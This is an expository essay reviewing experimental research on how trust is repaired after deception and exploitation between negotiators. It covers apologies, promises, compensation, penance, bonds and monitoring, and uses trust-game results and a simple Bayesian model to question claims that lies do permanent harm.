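Nearly all this evidence comes from people who imagined a violation. The students who judged the accountant had lost nothing by her tax return, and would not have to work with her if they were wrong. They also didn't know what had happened, and a denial is most likely to work on people who don't know. In a negotiation, the victim often knows what happened. Pat, for example, can't deny having ordered 100,000 labels, and can only dispute the reason. The findings on denial therefore apply best to a negotiator's reputation among third parties who have heard a rumour, and to hidden facts such as whether the seller really faced overtime.

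Fewer experiments have one player really exploit another, and their results are less clear-cut. In 2002 William Bottom and colleagues studied players who had broken off cooperation to take advantage of a partner. Admitting the act restored cooperation better than denying it after a brief relationship, but denial could work better after a longer one. Perhaps partners with a long history have more reason to want an innocent explanation. That would fit McAllister's argument that people explain away the failures of those they feel close to, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

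Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, used the trust game to separate the effects of an apology, which is about past conduct, from those of a promise, which is about future conduct. The effect of an apology depended on whether a promise came with it. In a repeated game, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, found that players whose partner had deceived them never fully trusted that partner again, even after an apology, a promise and a run of good conduct.

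The buyer of the machine is in that position. If the seller now tells her the whole truth, she learns that he can admit a lie, but a dishonest seller can also easily confess or make a promise. An earlier delivery date would be better evidence of whether she can trust him.

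## Whether compensation and consistent conduct restore trust

The buyer now knows that the seller lied about overtime. The seller could pay her for the delay, or he could keep his word for the next year. Either should give her better evidence that she can trust him than an apology would, because a payment costs him money and a year of good conduct means giving up whatever he could have gained by cheating.

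### Seven rounds with a scripted partner

In *Promises and Lies*, each of 262 participants received $6 a round and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner could return any amount of it. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. After each round, players were told what the partner had returned or would have returned, so even those who kept their money saw him behave badly and then well. They knew that there would be at least seven rounds and that they would be told when they reached the last one. Compared with keeping the money, passing it gained a player $3 if the partner returned $9 and lost her $6 if he returned nothing, so she could expect to gain by passing only if she thought the chance of getting $9 back was above two thirds.

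Before each of the first two rounds, half the players received a note promising them $12, and their partner broke both promises. Before round three, each player received a promise of $9 in every round "including the last one", an apology for taking so much, both, or neither. Each pass added $12 to the pair's total earnings, so the passing rates can be calculated from the pairs' average earnings.

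| Messages from the partner | Passed, rounds 1–2 | Passed, rounds 3–6 | Projected long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lies, then no message | 45% | 57% | 89% |
| No lies, then a promise | 50% | 86% | 90% |
| No lies, then an apology | 32% | 62% | 92% |
| No lies, then both | 58% | 79% | 86% |
| Lies, then no message | 71% | 36% | 52% |
| Lies, then a promise | 65% | 47% | 60% |
| Lies, then an apology | 62% | 39% | 58% |
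| Lies, then both | 69% | 50% | 73% |

Players whose partner had cheated them in silence trusted him again without any message once he started to behave well. The last column is a projection of the level at which the researchers' fitted curve flattens out. The curve leaves out the first round, before anyone had been betrayed, but the first group passed 45% of the time over two rounds, so at most 90% of them can have passed in the first. The projected 89% is therefore close to full repair, if the projection is right.

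Averaged over all the groups, lying earned the partner $3.57 more per round in the first two rounds but $2.53 less per round in the next four. This left him about $3 behind by the end of round six, though he would have come out ahead if he had left after round two.

The round-by-round differences between groups show how each message worked. Each figure is the gap in passing rates, in percentage points, between players who got the message and players with the same history who did not.

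| Round | Lies | Promise, no earlier lies | Promise after lies | Apology, no earlier lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +58 | +7 | +6 |
| 4 | −15 | +35 | +12 | +7 |
| 5 | −30 | +15 | +11 | +4 |
| 6 | −36 | +7 | +10 | +2 |
| Projected long run | −37 | 0 | +8 | +2 |

A promise from a partner who had not yet lied increased passing immediately, before he had done anything to earn trust. By round six, his conduct had shown he could be trusted, and the promise added little. When a partner had already broken two promises, making another in round three had almost no effect on passing.

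The evidence against the apology is weaker than it looks because the researchers ran the two apology-only groups in a separate period, and the group without lies passed only 32% of the time in the first two rounds, before it had received any apology. The apology also included no explanation or offer to make up the loss.

Passing fell sharply when the researchers announced the final round, which suggests that good conduct restored less trust than the passing rates imply. They estimated that a player with a 95% chance of passing in round six would have had only about a 46% chance in round seven, even though the partner had by then behaved well four times in a row. Much of the restored trust seems to have depended on the partner's interest in further rounds.

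At the end, the players also rated their trust in the partner and his honesty, integrity and reliability. Those he had cheated without lying to them, and who then saw five fair rounds but received no message, gave him an average of 3.48 out of 7. Those who had also received the promise gave him 4.77, though the promise made no difference to their projected passing. Players he had lied to gave him between 2.21 and 2.65, whatever message followed. People may start dealing with someone again well before they regard him as trustworthy.

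### Whether a lie does permanent harm

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. Bayesian learning gives a reason to doubt the word "never".

Suppose a player begins the game as if she had already seen her partner treat people fairly four times and badly once, so she expects a fair return with a chance of 4/5. She adds each new round to the tally. After two rounds in which he returns nothing, her estimate falls to 4/7, below two thirds, and she stops passing. Two fair rounds raise it to 6/9, or two thirds, and she can pass again in round five. A second player starts with the same tally but counts each broken promise as two bad rounds, because a partner who lies about his plans has cheated on purpose.

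| Before round | Estimate if he cheated in silence | Estimate if he also lied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 44% |
| 5 | 67% | 55% |
| 7 | 73% | 62% |
| 9 | 77% | 67% |
| 23 | 89% | 83% |

If the second player would not start passing again until round nine, the experiment, which ended in round seven, would make her look like someone whose trust never recovered.

This simple model also fits the pattern in the results. In round three neither player passes, so the lie seems to make no difference. A gap then opens when the first player crosses her threshold, and it closes only when the second crosses hers. A curve fitted to the rounds in which the gap is opening will tend to show it as permanent. The projected gap of 37 points is also uncertain, with a range from about 4 points to 70. Eric Bradlow, one of the researchers, was more cautious in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine,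 saying that after a lie "it's going to take even longer to recover".

A lie could still permanently damage the trust of someone who learns in this way. If she becomes certain that the partner is dishonest, no amount of good conduct will change her mind, because Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If she instead suspects that the good conduct is bait, as when a customer pays 95 invoices while planning to steal the last shipment, each fair round gives her very little evidence that the partner is honest.

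The most likely cause of permanent harm to trust is that the deceived person leaves. A buyer who catches a seller lying can go elsewhere and never see him behave well. The experiment's design ruled this out, because players saw every fair return, including returns on money they had refused to pass. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured recovery.

### How much the offender has to pay

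Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002), in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, studied penance, a loss the offender accepts to make amends. Their 225 students played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for points, and each point raised a player's chance of winning $10 by one percentage point. In each round, each player got 3.6 points if both cooperated and 0.03 if both refused. If only one refused, that player got 4 points and the other got none.

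The students believed they were playing one another, but a program made the other player's choices. It cooperated for five or fifteen rounds, refused for several straight rounds, then apologised and proposed a return to cooperation. Some students got only this message. The program also offered others one or two rounds in which it would cooperate while they refused, earning them 4 points per round. A third kind of offer left the amount open. The experimenter then announced that five rounds remained, so a selfish player no longer had any reason to cooperate.

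| What came with the apology | Cooperative choices in the last five rounds | Cooperated in the very last round | Never cooperated in the last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 2.16 | 24% | 40% |
| One round's payment | 3.50 | 36% | 11% |
| Two rounds' payment | 3.32 | 47% | 15% |
| "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" | 3.85 | 53% | 0% |

Payment worked much better than words, but doubling it did not reliably change the number of cooperative choices. The payments were also small compared with the harm. By then the average student had earned nothing in four rounds and 0.03 points in two others, a loss of about 21.5 points. One round's payment returned less than a fifth of that, and two rounds' payment little more than a third.

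As a costly signal, such a small payment proves almost nothing about the offender's character. While both sides are refusing, he earns 0.03 points a round. If he cooperates and lets the victim refuse, he earns nothing, so he gives up 0.03 points in that round. A cheat who wanted to restart cooperation and exploit the victim later would gladly do that. Bottom and colleagues think the payment's value was largely symbolic. The students may also have responded because, after a run of refusals, this was the first time the other player's actions had matched his words.

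How well the open offer worked depended on its wording. The first version asked "What will it take for you to cooperate again?", and 26 of the 43 students who received it asked for nothing. Those 26 cooperated an average of only 1.15 times in five, perhaps because the question seemed to make them responsible for the repair. The researchers recruited 40 more students for the version in the table, in which the offender takes that responsibility. Because these students were not part of the original random assignment, their slightly higher score may not mean much.

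The students who received the reworded offer asked for an average of 1.45 rounds of payment, worth about 6 points, or roughly a quarter of the loss. Across the open offers, students who asked for more later cooperated less and had a lower opinion of the other player. So a seller who asks the buyer how to put things right probably risks less than he fears. If she replies with a very large demand, it may be a sign that she does not expect to deal with him for long.

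Cooperation did not return to its old level. Students cooperated about 4.6 times in the first five rounds but 3.85 times in the last five, even after the reworded offer. Some of that drop must have come from knowing that the game was about to end. Every student's partner refused at some point, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop was lasting damage from the refusals.

The timing of a breach matters too. In a 1967 experiment, Samuel Komorita and John Mechling found that a breach did less damage to later cooperation after ten rounds of mutual cooperation than after four. In *When Trust Backfires*, Vogt, Watabe and Komiya report that this pattern depends on how much the players trust to begin with. In repeated games in the United States and Japan, people with low initial trust were more tolerant of early refusals, which they could put down to caution, and less tolerant of refusals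 once a relationship had formed. The reverse was true of people with high initial trust. A wary buyer who has come to trust a seller may therefore be less forgiving of a breach than a buyer who trusted the seller from the start.

### Deeds, apologies and promises

Neither of these games was a negotiation, but *Repairing violations of trustworthiness in negotiation* (Druckman, Lewicki and Doyle, 2019) reports three studies in which one side's conduct while bargaining damaged the other's opinion of it. The studies compared explanations or apologies with compensation for the loss the violation had caused. Compensation did more to repair the offender's reputation for trustworthiness. Combining it with an explanation or apology also had a strong effect, but the compensation accounted for that effect.

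Repair also worked better when the words or deeds addressed the past violation rather than the future. This suggests that a seller who pays the buyer for the weeks her production line was idle would repair his reputation more than one who offers a discount on the next machine.

The preference for the past seems to contradict *Promises and Lies*, in which a promise about the future worked and an apology for the past did not. The results may differ because a player who has to decide within minutes whether to risk another $6 cares mainly about what her partner will do next, while someone judging the offender's character may care more about whether he has faced up to what he did. The *Promises and Lies* experiment also gave the partner no way to compensate the player, so it did not test compensation, the remedy that worked best in the negotiation studies.

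Tomlinson also tried to explain why promises and apologies work by measuring interactional justice, the victim's sense that the offender had treated her with courtesy and properly explained what happened. Promises raised later trust entirely through this sense. Apologies also made victims feel better treated, but mainly after minor offences. Unlike Tomlinson, Schweitzer and colleagues found no reliable evidence that adding a promise changes the effect of an apology, but they had only about 30 to 40 players in each group and could easily have missed such a difference.

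If Tomlinson is right, a promise tells the victim what the offender plans to do and also shows her that he takes her seriously. Tomlinson's evidence that feeling fairly treated increases trust is weaker than his evidence that a promise does. He assigned the messages but not how fairly the victims felt treated, so anything else that made a person both feel better treated and trust more would produce the same pattern.

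In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the messages or limited what players could say. In *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, Schniter and Sheremeta (2012) let trustees make their own promises before a trust game. They then announced an unexpected second game, and trustees who had broken their promises could send one message before it began. This is closer to a real negotiation, where offenders have to choose their own words and victims know they did.

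### Monitoring and guarantees

The buyer could also keep dealing with the seller under inspections, penalties or a guarantee. As the maintenance contract shows, whether these protections repair trust or only make it unnecessary depends on how complete they are.

Suppose the lie has cut her estimate of the probability that he is honest to 0.3. She gains $7,000 in a year when he does the work and loses $18,000 in a year when he doesn't, so without protection she needs an estimate of at least 0.72 to pay him. He offers a $10,000 bond, which a neutral engineer will hand to her on finding the machine neglected. Neglect saves him $9,000, so the bond makes it unprofitable and she can safely pay him. But as with the customer whose bank guaranteed his payments, five good years under the bond leave her estimate at 0.3. The bond has taken the place of trust, so she has to stop paying if it lapses.

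A smaller bond can restore trust, at some risk to the buyer. With a $6,000 bond, a dishonest seller still gains $3,000 by neglecting the machine. Suppose, leaving future business aside, that half of dishonest sellers would neglect it. The chance that the work gets done is then 0.65, and since the bond cuts the buyer's loss to $12,000 if it isn't, she gains $350 on average by paying. Each good year is now evidence that the seller is honest, and raises her estimate of that chance from 0.3 to 0.46, then 0.63, then 0.77. After the third year, the estimate is high enough for her to do without the bond.

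She may also learn about his honesty from the offer of a bond. If every honest seller in his position would volunteer the $10,000 bond and only half the dishonest ones would, the offer alone raises her estimate of the probability that he is honest from 0.3 to 0.46. She learns less if she had to demand the bond.

The experiments on structural remedies leave open whether such remedies restore trust. In the two experiments reported in *A cognitive process model of trust repair*, compensation and structural change worked in the same way as an extensive apology, by making a repeat offense seem unlikely. But a victim may believe a repeat is unlikely because she thinks the offender has changed or because she thinks he can no longer get away with it.

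Druckman and colleagues found that a third party who intervened actively in a negotiation did more to repair trust than a passive monitor. They measured how trustworthy the offender seemed, so the result suggests that people give offenders some credit for good conduct even when it is supervised, contrary to what Malhotra and Murnighan's account of contracts would predict. Removing the supervisor would test whether that credit is deserved and whether it lasts. In Malhotra and Murnighan's experiment, trust fell sharply when the contract was removed, though neither side had wronged the other. It might well fall further after a violation.

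### How long repair lasts

In *Trust dynamics and repair* (2017), Lewicki argued that most advice on repairing trust goes beyond the evidence. He said that researchers did not know whether changing the explanation, restoring the balance or changing the structure works, "and over what time period". He complained that studies cover very short periods and that nobody checks whether trust has returned to its previous level. He added that researchers had not followed up over time on the finding that trust is harder to repair after dishonesty than after incompetence.

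His claim that nobody measures repair is a little too strong. *Promises and Lies* recorded trust in every round, before and after the violation, and Bottom and colleagues counted cooperation at the start and end of the game. He is right that the studies cover short periods. The first experiment lasted an hour and a half and the second an hour, and both used strangers who would never meet. The accountant experiments did not track any individual's trust over time.

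Later studies address parts of the criticism. Lewicki's own work with Druckman and colleagues compares remedies directly but does not examine how long their effects last. Campagna and colleagues' 2022 experiments did follow people for two weeks. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, tested apologies in a large natural field experiment, in which people went about their ordinary business unaware that they were being studied. Lockey (2017), in *The Role of Emotions and Individual Differences in the Trust Repair Process*, surveyed Volkswagen owners after the company's emissions scandal. These owners had really been deceived about an expensive purchase, but Lockey surveyed them only once.

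Research from 2025 and 2026 has not filled the gap. Maliqi and colleagues' experiment was about a fictional job candidate, and the 2026 Australian study was about apologies in public life. *Trust Breach Dynamics* (Driscoll, 2025), a doctoral thesis, is about how people respond to a breach, actively or passively. Some researchers have begun to survey people at work in several waves to see how long a single event affects their trust. These surveys would show how fast trust recovers when nobody intervenes, but not whether a payment or a guarantee speeds recovery, because people who make amends after a breach probably differ in other ways from people who don't.
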